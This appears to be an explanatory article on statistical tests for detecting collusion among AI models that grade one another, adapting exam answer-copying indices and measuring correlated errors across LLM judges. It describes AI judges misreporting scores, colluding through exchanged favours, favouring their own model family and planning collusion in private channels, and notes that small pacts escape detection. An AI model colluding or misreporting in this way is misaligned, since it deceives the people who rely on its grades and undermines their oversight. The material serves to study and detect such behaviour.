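# Statistical tests for collusion among AI systems that evaluate one another

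## What would count as collusion when AI systems grade one another?

Collusion tests for AI judges are statistical methods for detecting coordinated false reports among AI models that grade other models' work. Researchers developed most of these methods for people, such as conference reviewers or students who mark each other's essays. The methods are harder to apply to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because LLMs learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so two of them often make the same mistake without coordinating. Agreement between two LLMs can therefore be much weaker evidence of collusion than the same agreement between two people.

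A judge here is a person or model that reports a score, label or preference on someone else's work. The candidate is the person or model that did the work. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, training data or ancestry, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models.

### Where AI already grades AI

The simplest arrangement is one model scoring another model's output. *Skewed Score*, a UK AI Security Institute study of these "autograders", describes the practice as increasingly common, with mixed reliability. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had GPT-5.5 compare article reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by well-paid human experts. They chose a judge from a different model family so that it would share no lineage with Claude.

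Other researchers use panels of AI judges. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash decided by majority vote whether an AI reviewer had found the errors that researchers planted in scientific papers. Unclear verdicts went back to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged them alone with the full paper in view, so a blind spot that affected its first vote could also affect the final verdict.

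AI also reviews papers for conferences. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one review labelled as AI-generated. Those reviews carried no scores and replaced no human reviewer. AI had a much larger role at Agents4Science, a small conference held in October 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI models were the primary authors, and that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored all 253 complete submissions. Only the 79 papers with the highest average scores went to a human expert. GPT, Gemini and Claude models had also helped to write many of the accepted papers, so the same model families were both authors and reviewers.

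Grades can also become the reward that training pushes a model to increase. Shankle, in *Benchmarking Pro- and Antisocial Collusion in LLM Grading*, treats this as a principal-agent problem: the developer delegates grading to a model whose aims may differ from its instructions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes evaluating and training LLMs by peer prediction, which scores a judge by how its reports relate to other judges' reports, without an answer key. Its theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, but not collusion, which the paper lists as an open problem. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), one cohort of models sets the tasks, answers them and judges the answers.

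Judges who are also competitors have a reason to misreport. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys contests in which the competitors choose the winner. Employees competing for promotion gave their coworkers lower grades, and entrepreneurs competing for loans slanted their reports in favour of friends and family. Collusion is narrower than misreporting, much of which needs no partner, since a competitor can gain by marking down its closest rival.

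### One high score, three possible causes

Suppose three invented model families, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each supply one judge and one candidate. The candidates answer the same 100 questions, and every judge marks every answer pass or fail. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The table gives the number of answers each judge passed.

| | Ash candidate | Birch candidate | Cedar candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
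| **Ash judge** | 72 | 59 | 50 |
| **Birch judge** | 64 | 58 | 51 |
| **Cedar judge** | 60 | 57 | 52 |

Ash's candidate got 60 questions right, so the 72 in the top left cell is 12 too high. Judges can differ a great deal in severity. At Agents4Science, GPT-5 gave the submissions an average of 2.30 out of 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same papers 4.23. But general leniency does not explain the Ash judge's error, because its scores for the other two candidates are within two points of the other judges' scores.

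The 72 could come from collusion, in which two or more judges misreport and each judge's reports depend on an agreement or expected benefit shared with the others. In that case, the Ash judge passes 12 wrong answers from its own family's candidate on the understanding that the Birch judge will pass some of them too, so that Ash is not the only lenient judge. In return, the Ash judge will do the same for Birch's candidate when it is up for a prize. This is collusion because the Ash judge would go back to honest marking if the Birch judge withdrew. A judge that inflates its own candidate's score whatever the others do is misreporting alone.

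Human institutions define collusion slightly differently. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), another large AI conference, forbids authors to "secretly cooperate with reviewers" or with the senior reviewers above them to get favourable reviews. In the example, each family is both author and reviewer, so a deal between two judges is also a deal between two authors.

Correlated error would produce the same number. Judges' errors are correlated when they are wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates and the items' difficulty would predict. Suppose 12 of Ash's wrong answers divide by a quantity that might be zero. The Ash judge, which learned from much the same material as the candidate, misses the error all 12 times. The Birch judge misses it four times, and the Cedar judge never does. Every judge has reported its best assessment, even though the Ash and Birch judges missed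 the same error in four answers.

A third explanation is family preference, which is support that a judge gives to candidates of its own family beyond what their quality explains. The Ash judge might pass borderline answers because they read like its own prose, while the Birch judge's four extra passes are unrelated slips. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found family preference of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in all four families of openly available models it tested, using judges that never saw their own output. It compared different judges' grades for the same candidate, which in the table means reading down the Ash column. Reading along the Ash row would confuse favouritism with quality, because Ash's candidate is the best of the three.

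The causes can also combine. A model may overlook its relatives' errors because it finds their prose persuasive, and a colluding judge may also have honest blind spots. An organiser who lets judges read one another's marks can also create agreement without any collusion. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measures how far each judge's ratings move from its blind ratings of the same answer when it can see context from its peers.

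### How a statistical test works

Suppose the organiser has gold labels for Ash's answers, meaning correct answers to the items known independently of the judges under test. Forty of Ash's 100 answers are wrong. The judges passed all 60 right answers. The Ash judge also passed 12 of the wrong ones, and the Birch judge passed four, all among those 12. Is that overlap suspicious?

An answer needs a null model, a statistical description of how honest judges would report, against which the organiser compares the data. The crudest null model treats every wrong answer as equally likely to fool the Birch judge, whatever the Ash judge did. A permutation test puts this to work by shuffling the data to break the suspected link. The organiser leaves the Ash judge's 12 errors in place, scatters the Birch judge's four errors at random over the 40 wrong answers, counts the overlap, and repeats this thousands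 of times. In a case this small, exact counting gives the same result without the shuffling. There are 91,390 ways to choose four answers from 40, and 495 of them lie wholly inside the 12:

495 / 91,390 ≈ 0.0054

So honest judges, on this null model, would show such an overlap about once in 185 tries. Statisticians call that figure the p-value.

The crude null model is flawed because some wrong answers are much more deceptive than others. If 20 of the 40 are so absurd that no competent judge would pass them, the organiser should shuffle the Birch judge's errors only among the 20 plausible ones. There are 4,845 ways to choose four answers from 20, so the p-value becomes 495 / 4,845, or about 0.10, and the same overlap is no longer remarkable.

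What the better null model assumes is conditional independence: once the true answer and the item's difficulty are fixed, one judge's report says nothing about another's. With r₁ and r₂ for the two reports, t for the true answer and d for the difficulty, the assumption reads

P(r₁, r₂ | t, d) = P(r₁ | t, d) × P(r₂ | t, d).

Honest human examiners who work separately may come fairly close to making independent errors on items of similar difficulty, but models often do not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that ask how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. A hundred people had labelled each item. Kohli used the majority label as the true answer and the spread of labels as the measure of difficulty, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. In all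 10,000 shuffles, the average correlation between judges was lower than in the original data.

Kohli attributes the excess to the models making the same mistakes rather than to a pact. Part of it may also come from the measure of difficulty, since an item that is easy for people can be hard for every model at once. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, likewise found that the scoring errors of up to eight LLM paper reviewers were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. A test that rejects conditional independence shows that the judges' decisions are dependent in some way, which was already likely for AI judges, but it does not distinguish collusion from correlated error.

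One measure of a test's performance is its false positive rate, the probability that it flags honest judges. If the null model is right, an organiser who flags every p-value below 0.05 will have a false positive rate of about 5%. With the crude null model above, which ignores difficulty, the test would flag honest judges far more often.

The other number is power, the probability that a test flags collusion when collusion is present. Power depends heavily on how much the colluders do. If the Birch judge had passed only two wrong answers as a favour, both among the Ash judge's 12, even the crude null model would give a p-value of 0.085. A pact that small could never produce a p-value below 0.05, so the test has no power against it. A third favour would lower the p-value to 0.022. More questions would also increase power, because they would give the colluders more chances to coincide.

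A separate problem with large panels is that testing every pair of judges produces false positives. Three judges form three pairs, Kohli's nine form 36, and the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, form 210. Even if every judge were honest and every null model correct, testing all pairs at the 5% level would flag about two of the 36 and ten or eleven of the 210. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The crude test's p-value of 0.0054 is below the resulting threshold for three pairs (0.017) but above the one for 36 (0.0014). A stricter threshold also reduces the power of each test, so an organiser who tests every pair in a big panel will miss pacts that a single, well-chosen test would have caught.

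### Why the tests look at reports and not at intentions

Rules for people rely on intent. The word "secretly" in the NeurIPS rule describes a state of mind, and the conference lets the accused respond before it decides. It is much less clear what would count as intent in a model, or as evidence of it. A model's explanation of why it passed an answer is also output from the system under suspicion, and researchers disagree about whether words like "meant to" apply to models at all.

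Stated plans are poor evidence too. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents a shared task and let some of them talk on a private channel. They found agents that planned in writing to collude but then often chose actions that were not collusive, a pattern they call "collusion on paper". An auditor who saw only the messages would have concluded that these agents colluded. Under the paper's definition of collusive action, which requires no access to motives, a coalition colludes when its choices leave the group's objective at least a set amount short of what normal operation would achieve. That condition alone would also catch two agents that were merely bad at the task, which is one reason to read it together with the messages. Nakamura and colleagues say only that the agents behave "as if" they were pursuing a hidden aim, and they treat that aim as the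 auditor's abstraction.

The definition of collusion given earlier is similar. It depends on whether the reports would have been different without the agreement or the expected benefit, both of which an experimenter can vary. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) uses the right kind of design to study a different bias. AI reviewers scored the same papers several times, with only the authors' statement about their use of AI changed. Each version also got a second review, which showed how much scores vary when nothing changes. Score differences beyond that variation came from the statement.

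The organiser in the example could likewise change who benefits. The judges would mark Ash's 100 answers again, along with Birch's, after being told that only the Birch candidate's score counts towards the prize. If the 12 extra passes came from a shared blind spot, the Ash judge should miss the division by zero in the same answers as before, because the mathematics is unchanged. If they came from a pact, the extra passes should shift to Birch's wrong answers. If they came from a preference for Ash's prose, they should still go to Ash's answers.

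Such a shift doesn't prove that the judges have an agreement, since a judge that inflates scores without one may also stop when its candidate has nothing to win. The organiser would need a second change that affects only the partner, such as telling the Birch judge that Ash's judge has left the panel and will not return favours. If the Birch judge then stops passing Ash's wrong answers, its reports depended on the exchange. If two judges kept up their favours through both changes, this evidence would not distinguish them from two judges with the same blind spot.

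## When do two graders agree too much to be independent?

Educators have searched exam papers for suspicious agreement since the 1920s, and their tests for copying on multiple-choice exams are the most developed tests of agreement. These tests also apply to judges, because a judge who marks 100 answers pass or fail is in effect taking a 100-question exam with two options per question.

### Why shared mistakes count for more

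Two students who know the material will give many of the same right answers even if they work independently, but they are much less likely to choose the same wrong option. Suppose each question has four options, each student has an 80% chance of getting it right, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. If the students work independently, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both choose the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.013. If one copies everything from the other, those probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.2. A shared right answer is therefore only 1.25 times as likely under copying as under independence, while a shared wrong answer is 15 times as likely.

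Levitt and Lin (2015), in *Catching Cheating Students*, found the same contrast in a science course at a top American university. On a 50-question midterm, students in adjacent seats shared 1.1 more wrong answers and 1.2 more right answers than other pairs. The extra wrong answers stood out because a typical pair shared only 2.34 wrong answers. Levitt and Lin then calculated how many matches to expect from each pair, given both students' marks. Neighbours were about 62 times as likely as a random pair to be in the top 0.1% for unexpected shared mistakes. Unexpected shared right answers pointed to only four pairs, two of which had already been identified from shared mistakes.

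Some tests therefore ignore right answers. In *A statistical test for detecting answer copying on multiple-choice tests*, van der Linden and Sotaridona reasoned that students know, guess or copy each answer, and that a student who cannot see another's paper can only know or guess, so they counted matching wrong options. Most widely used indices count every match, right or wrong, and use the expected number of matches to discount the unsurprising ones.

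### From a count of matches to a score

Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, gives the results for a class of 348 students who answered 50 questions. Two of them, numbers 53 and 195, gave the same answer to 47. To judge whether 47 is too many, he first estimates each student's chance of getting each question right:

p = (1 − (1 − r)ᵃ)^(1/a)

Here r is the share of the class that got the question right. Each student has a number a, set so that their average chance of a correct answer over the whole exam equals their actual mark. An average student has a = 1, which makes p equal to r. A stronger student with a = 2 has a chance of about 0.92 of correctly answering a question that 60% of the class got right.

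Next comes the chance that two students match on a question, either because both are right or because both choose the same wrong option:

m = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × Σw²

Each w is the share of the class's wrong answers that went to a given wrong option. If these shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the average student and the stronger one match on that question with probability 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.08 × 0.38, or about 0.56, of which shared mistakes contribute only 0.012.

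Adding up m over all 50 questions gives the expected number of matches, which for students 53 and 195 is 25.96. Adding up m(1 − m) gives the variance, and its square root is the standard deviation, 3.30. The score is the excess over expectation, measured in standard deviations:

z = (47 − 0.5 − 25.96) / 3.30 ≈ 6.2

The 0.5 corrects for using a smooth normal curve to describe a whole-number count. Students 195 and 53 shared 29 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and those 18 were all the mistakes student 195 made.

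The best-known index of this type is omega, which Wollack introduced in 1997. Sunbul and Yormaz (2018), in *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters*, give the formula as

ω = (h − ΣPᵢ) / √(ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)),

where h is the observed number of matches. Pᵢ is the probability that the suspected copier, given his or her ability, would choose the option that the suspected source actually chose on question i. Wollack took these probabilities from the nominal response model, in which the chance of choosing option v is

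exp(ξᵥ + λᵥθ) / Σᵤ exp(ξᵤ + λᵤθ).

The student's ability is θ, ξ describes how popular each option is, and λ describes how that popularity changes with ability. A wrong option that attracts mainly weak students has a higher probability for a weak student than for a strong one. Wesolowsky simplifies this by assuming that all students who answer wrongly choose among the wrong options with the same probabilities.

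His index is also symmetric, giving each pair one score without distinguishing the copier from the source. Omega gives each pair two scores, one for each direction. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014) point out in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* that omega may indicate that A copied from B but not that B copied from A. They consider omega's approach more suitable when one student copies from another who is not cooperating, and the symmetric approach better when two students work out their answers together. A pact between judges is closer to two students working together.

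The generalized binomial test is symmetric too, but it replaces the normal curve with an exact calculation. Van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006), in *Detecting Answer Copying When the Regular Response Process Follows a Known Response Model*, derived the exact distribution of chance matches. With mᵢ for the chance of a match on question i, the probability of exactly k matches is

f(k) = Σ over all sets S of k questions of [ Π(i in S) mᵢ × Π(i not in S) (1 − mᵢ) ],

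and the p-value is the sum of f(k) from the observed number of matches upwards. A computer need not list all the sets, because it can build the distribution one question at a time. After question q, there are k matches either because there were k − 1 before and this question matched, or because there were already k and it did not. Wesolowsky makes the same exact calculation for pairs near his cutoff. For students 53 and 195 it gives a p-value of 7 in a trillion.

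### One in a thousand, 60,000 times over

Thompson, in *Wollack 1997 Omega Collusion Index*, gives 3.09 as the default cutoff for both omega and Wesolowsky's index in his company's software. An honest pair should exceed it about one time in a thousand. That is a reasonable standard for a pair already under suspicion, for example because an invigilator saw something during the exam. But a class of 348 contains 348 × 347 / 2 = 60,378 pairs, so testing them all would flag about 60 honest pairs.

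An organiser can apply the Bonferroni correction by multiplying each p-value by the number of pairs, instead of lowering the threshold. The result is an upper limit on the chance that an entirely honest class would produce at least one pair that extreme. Wesolowsky's program flagged every pair with a corrected value below 1, which corresponds to a z of at least 4.15, and found six.

| Students | Matches out of 50 | Expected matches | p-value | p-value × 60,378 |
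|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 and 195 | 47 | 25.96 | 0.000000000007 | 0.0000004 |
| 48 and 188 | 42 | 24.42 | 0.00000006 | 0.003 |
| 82 and 241 | 42 | 25.54 | 0.0000003 | 0.016 |
| 49 and 126 | 43 | 27.91 | 0.0000010 | 0.063 |
| 173 and 205 | 44 | 29.66 | 0.0000017 | 0.10 |
| 14 and 80 | 41 | 27.11 | 0.000010 | 0.62 |

The number of matches is a poor guide by itself. Students 173 and 205 had 44 matches, but the evidence against them is weaker than against two pairs with 42, because the model predicted more matches for them based on their marks. With the usual limit of 0.05 on the corrected value, only the first three pairs would remain. But the seating plan, which the program had not used, showed that the students in all six pairs had sat next to each other, so the stricter limit would probably have missed three guilty pairs.

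Wesolowsky's simulations of honest classes also suggest that the Bonferroni correction is overcautious, since false accusations were between 6 and 83 times rarer than its limit allowed. Romero and colleagues use a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. The organiser ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than the chosen limit times its rank divided by the number of tests, and flags every pair up to that point. With a 5% limit, the fifth pair in the table needs a p-value no greater than 0.05 × 5 / 60,378, or about 0.000004. It passes, but the sixth pair doesn't meet its own threshold. The procedure's guarantee, as Romero and colleagues state it, requires the tests of honest pairs to be independent, which is doubtful when the same person belongs to hundreds of pairs.

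Another option is to test fewer pairs. If the 348 students sat in a single column, only 347 pairs would be neighbours, and the correction would be far smaller. An organiser of AI judges could test only the pairs that have something to trade, as long as they choose those pairs before looking at the scores.

### What the indices catch and miss

Romero and colleagues measured false positives with real answers from 12 national exams in Colombia by pairing students who sat in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. At a nominal rate of one in a thousand, omega with a normal curve flagged between 0.52 and 1.07 of every 1,000 pairs, depending on the exam. The exact version of Wesolowsky's index flagged between 0.66 and 2.15. When the researchers overwrote some answers to imitate copying, omega with the normal curve had the highest power of the indices that kept to the nominal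 rate.

Sunbul and Yormaz simulated students who copied a quarter of the answers on an 80-question test. Omega caught at least 93% of the copiers when the copied questions were hard and did not sharply separate strong students from weak ones. When the questions were easy and did separate them sharply, the detection rate ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the abilities of the two students. An able student who copies right answers to easy questions adds almost no matches beyond those the model already predicts. Among honest pairs of below-average students, Sunbul and Yormaz found false positive rates of up to 11%, although their loosest threshold was 5%. They also cite a 2012 simulation by Zopluoglu and Davenport in which the binomial test was slightly more powerful than omega, but neither detected small amounts of copying.

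Uçar and Doğan (2026), in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, also found that the binomial test did better than omega. In their simulations of a 30-question exam, omega had more false positives in every condition and generally less power. This seems to contradict Romero and colleagues, who found that the exact, symmetric version of omega, which has the same form as the binomial test, came second to the normal-curve version. But Uçar and Doğan recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong, so their tests couldn't use which wrong option a student chose. An organiser has the same limitation when judges report only pass or fail.

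Uçar and Doğan got their best results by screening students first. They used the Kullback–Leibler index, which measures the distance between two probability distributions, to find students whose apparent ability changed suspiciously, then compared only those students with their neighbours. In the condition where omega alone did best, it falsely flagged about three students in 150, and with the screen it falsely flagged virtually none. They also report that power rose, which is harder to believe because a screen only removes people from consideration. The rise probably comes from differences in which pairs each procedure tested and counted.

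### From pairs to groups

Collusion can involve more than two people. In *Comparing Clustering Methods in Group-level Test Collusion Detection*, Peng joined pairs into groups, merging two groups whenever the binomial test flagged even one link between them. Peng tried this on data from a professional licensing exam, in which the test company had flagged some candidates for obtaining questions in advance. At one test centre, the largest group contained five of the six flagged candidates, but also 41% of the others. The method is prone to this because one false link can add a whole group of honest people. Some of the others may also have cheated without the company noticing.

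*Question-Score Identity Detection (Q-SID)* (Yan, Li and Biggin, 2024) describes a more careful procedure that uses only the points each student got for each question, so it also works for written answers. For every pair of students, it counts the questions on which both got the same number of points. It then subtracts each student's median count across all classmates from their highest count with any one classmate. This mostly corrects for strong students, who match many classmates simply because they get full marks. Finally, it divides the result by the typical value among students with similar total marks to get the student's collusion score.

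In large classes, Q-SID links a student to his or her closest match if both have collusion scores of at least 1.23 and at least one reaches 1.50. Links that share a student form a group. Two groups merge if at least two members of one have the same second-closest match in the other.

Yan and colleagues estimate the false positive rate in two ways. They ran Q-SID on 36 strictly supervised exams taken by 10,816 students, whom they assumed to be honest. It put 0.56% of them in groups at the loosest threshold and 0.04% at the strictest. For each new exam, Q-SID also simulates more than 100,000 students who answer independently but reproduce that exam's pattern of marks, including the tendency of students who do well on one hard question to do well on others. It discards any group in a range where more than 0.8% of the simulated students would be flagged.

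On two unsupervised online exams, Q-SID found 44 of 50 students whom Yan and colleagues had identified as colluders by reading their written answers. That figure is somewhat inflated because Yan and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same two exams. Power fell on shorter exams, from about 80% with 83 questions to 55% with 60 and 10% with 20. Q-SID detected 56% of the colluders when it used the 50 questions on which marks varied most, but 7% when it used the 50 on which they varied least. Yan and colleagues advise against accusing individuals on the basis of multiple-choice results, since there are no written answers to check.

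Q-SID is a poor fit for panels of AI judges. It needs at least 25 participants, and Kohli's panel had nine. Subtracting the median also works only if most of a participant's partners are honest. If one model family supplied more than half the judges and they all colluded, their agreement would become the baseline.

### "We studied together"

Wesolowsky reports that students accused of copying usually say their answers are similar because they studied together. The null model addresses part of this defence, since it predicts that two strong students will share many right answers and that a popular wrong option will produce matches. But it estimates popularity from the whole class, so if two friends learned the same unusual mistake from the same notes, it counts their agreement as excess.

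To separate the effect of studying together from that of copying, we have to look at pairs who could have studied together but could not have copied. Study partners sit all over the room, so if studying together were enough to trigger the test, it should flag many pairs in distant seats. In about 40 classes, Wesolowsky found only one such pair, who had taken the exam in different rooms and whose score was close to the cutoff. All the other flagged pairs had sat in adjacent seats, one behind the other.

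Levitt and Lin tested the defence more directly. Before the final exam in the science course, students chose seats, and the researchers recorded who sat next to whom, then moved everyone to random seats. The move could not change how much students had studied together, but pairs who had chosen to sit together no longer had unusual numbers of wrong answers in common. There was a small excess of shared right answers at the extreme, which Levitt and Lin suggest could come from shared knowledge. The following year, they found no excess of shared right or wrong answers among students who named each other as study partners in a survey.

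The defence is weak for students but much stronger for AI judges, which may have learned most of what they know from the same text. Given the shared errors that Kohli found, an index with cutoffs set for students would probably flag many honest AI judges.

### The same test with verdicts in place of answers

To apply the test to judges, an organiser with gold labels replaces matching wrong answers with matching wrong verdicts. Let W be the number of items on which two judges give the same wrong verdict, and let e₁ᵢ and e₂ᵢ be each judge's estimated chance of being wrong on item i. For pass-or-fail marking,

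z = (W − Σe₁ᵢe₂ᵢ) / √(Σe₁ᵢe₂ᵢ(1 − e₁ᵢe₂ᵢ)).

In the earlier example, the Ash judge passed 12 of Ash's 40 wrong answers, and the Birch judge passed four of the same 12. If every wrong answer is equally deceptive, the expected overlap is 40 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.08, so z is about 2.6. If only 20 of the 40 could fool anyone, the expected overlap doubles to 2.4 and z falls to 1.1. Neither z reaches 3.09. Counting all matching verdicts on the 40 answers, including the 28 that both judges correctly failed, weakens the evidence, lowering z to 1.9 if the answers are equally deceptive. For counts this small, the exact calculation is safer than the normal approximation.

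Pass-or-fail marking also makes shared mistakes weaker evidence of copying than they are in multiple-choice exams, because two judges who both err always give the same wrong answer. If two judges are each right 80% of the time, a shared mistake is five times as likely under copying as under independence. For equally accurate students choosing among four options, it is 15 times as likely. An organiser can recover some of the lost evidence by asking judges for more than a verdict, such as the line where a proof first goes wrong.

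The chance of an error on a given item is harder to estimate for judges than for students. Wesolowsky could estimate a question's difficulty from 348 students, so a few cheats barely affected the estimate. In a panel of three, if two judges collude to pass the same wrong answer, it looks like an answer most judges would pass, and the test assigns a high probability to their agreeing. The estimates should therefore come from judges outside the panel, ideally ones that were trained similarly to the suspects and have nothing to gain from colluding.

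There is no complete equivalent of the seating plan either. An organiser can keep judges from seeing one another's reports, and if the excess agreement then disappears, it probably came from communication during the grading. But separating the judges would not remove the effects of an arrangement that was in place before the grading began, or of a shared blind spot.

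## How much do AI judges agree when nobody is colluding?

A copying test is fair to AI judges only if the organiser knows how often honest judges make the same mistakes. Kohli's panel of nine models is useful for measuring this because the judges had no opportunity to collude. Each model received one pair of sentences at a time, replied with a single word, could not see the other judges' answers, and had nothing to gain from any particular label.

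### Nine judges, about two votes

The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Their error rates on the 1,000 items ranged from 28% to 36%. People found the items hard too. At least 80 of the 100 human labellers agreed on only 179 items.

Kohli measured how far two judges err together with the phi coefficient:

φ = (J − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

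J is the share of items both judges got wrong, and e₁ and e₂ are their separate error rates. φ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Over the 36 pairs, φ averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603.

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys converts this average into a number of votes. If k judges have the same error rate and the same correlation φ with one another, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be for k independent judges. The panel therefore carries as much information as

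n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent judges. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four add only 0.22. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges could not provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also estimated how much accuracy the panel loses because its judges aren't independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters who are each better than chance becomes almost infallible as their number grows. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, recorded how often each judge gave each label at each level, and simulated nine independent judges by drawing each vote separately from those rates, 10,000 times per item. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one, which barely beat its best member at 71.8%. Shared difficulty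 explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent.

Kohli's permutation test gives a similar result. Shuffling reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty, as measured by disagreement among people, explains less than a sixth of the original correlation. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' answers more random left the panel with between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the number to 1.94.

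Other panels of AI judges have produced similar numbers. In *SynthAVE*, the errors of the 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives a ceiling of 1.4 to 2.0 votes for a pool of 13 judges, but it uses the correlation between the judges' scores instead of their errors. Two good judges should give similar scores even if their errors are unrelated, so using scores overstates the shared error and makes the ceiling too low.

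Kohli estimates that human panels judging the same kind of items have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favors people because Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pooled human answers, so no individual's errors carry over from one item to the next. Two people who share a misconception would therefore look independent in these data, unlike two models that share one.

### Every pair fails the copying test

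Now suppose an organiser who knows none of this applies the test from the exam hall. Two typical judges from such a panel are each wrong on 32% of 1,000 items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. If they were independent, they would both be wrong on 1,000 × 0.32 × 0.32, or about 102 items. The number that actually occurs follows from the definition of φ:

1,000 × (0.32² + 0.39 × 0.32 × 0.68) ≈ 187

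The standard deviation under independence is √(1,000 × 0.1024 × 0.8976), or about 9.6, so

z = (187 − 102) / 9.6 ≈ 8.9.

The usual cutoff is 3.09. The table shows the same calculation for the least and most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, using each pair's own error rates. An item counts whenever both judges got it wrong, even if they chose different wrong labels.

| Pair | Error correlation | Shared errors if independent | Actual shared errors | z |
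|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout | 0.161 | 108 | 143 | 3.6 |
| Typical pair | 0.39 | 102 | 187 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.603 | 103 | 234 | 13.7 |

Even the least correlated pair exceeds the cutoff, so the test would flag all 36 pairs as colluding. They would all still be flagged after a Bonferroni correction, because dividing the 5% significance level among 36 tests raises the cutoff only to about 3.0.

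Collecting more data makes the test more likely to flag honest pairs. A longer exam helps to separate cheats from honest pairs of students, but with AI judges z grows with the square root of the number of items whether or not anyone is cheating. The typical honest pair passes 3.09 after about 120 items. Correcting for difficulty as Kohli did helps only a little, raising the expected number of shared errors to about 115 and lowering the typical pair's z to about 7.

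### Better models make more similar mistakes

Nine models are a small sample, and their errors could be unusually alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined many more models, using their answers on two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Every pair on that leaderboard agreed more often than they would have by picking at random.

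On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. The models may share an origin that neither company has disclosed, and an organiser who matched judges by their published origins would miss it.

Some of this agreement comes from wrong options that would tempt anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models failing the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

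Kim and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict which pairs will err together. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and two with the same architecture 7.6 points more often, other things being equal. Accuracy was also a predictor, and on HELM it was a stronger one than company. Two accurate models tended to share errors even if they came from different developers.

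Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. To find the observed agreement on a question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. They then average over the questions. The chance agreement is

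p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and positive values mean they agree more.

Unlike an older measure called error consistency, κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Suppose two models fail every question on a four-option exam but never choose the same option. Error consistency records only whether each answer is right, so it rates them as identical. Their κ is (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), or −0.5. With only two options, the distinction disappears. If the typical pair in the table above had been marking pass or fail, they would have agreed on 73.5% of items against 56.5% by chance, and κ would be 0.39, the same as φ.

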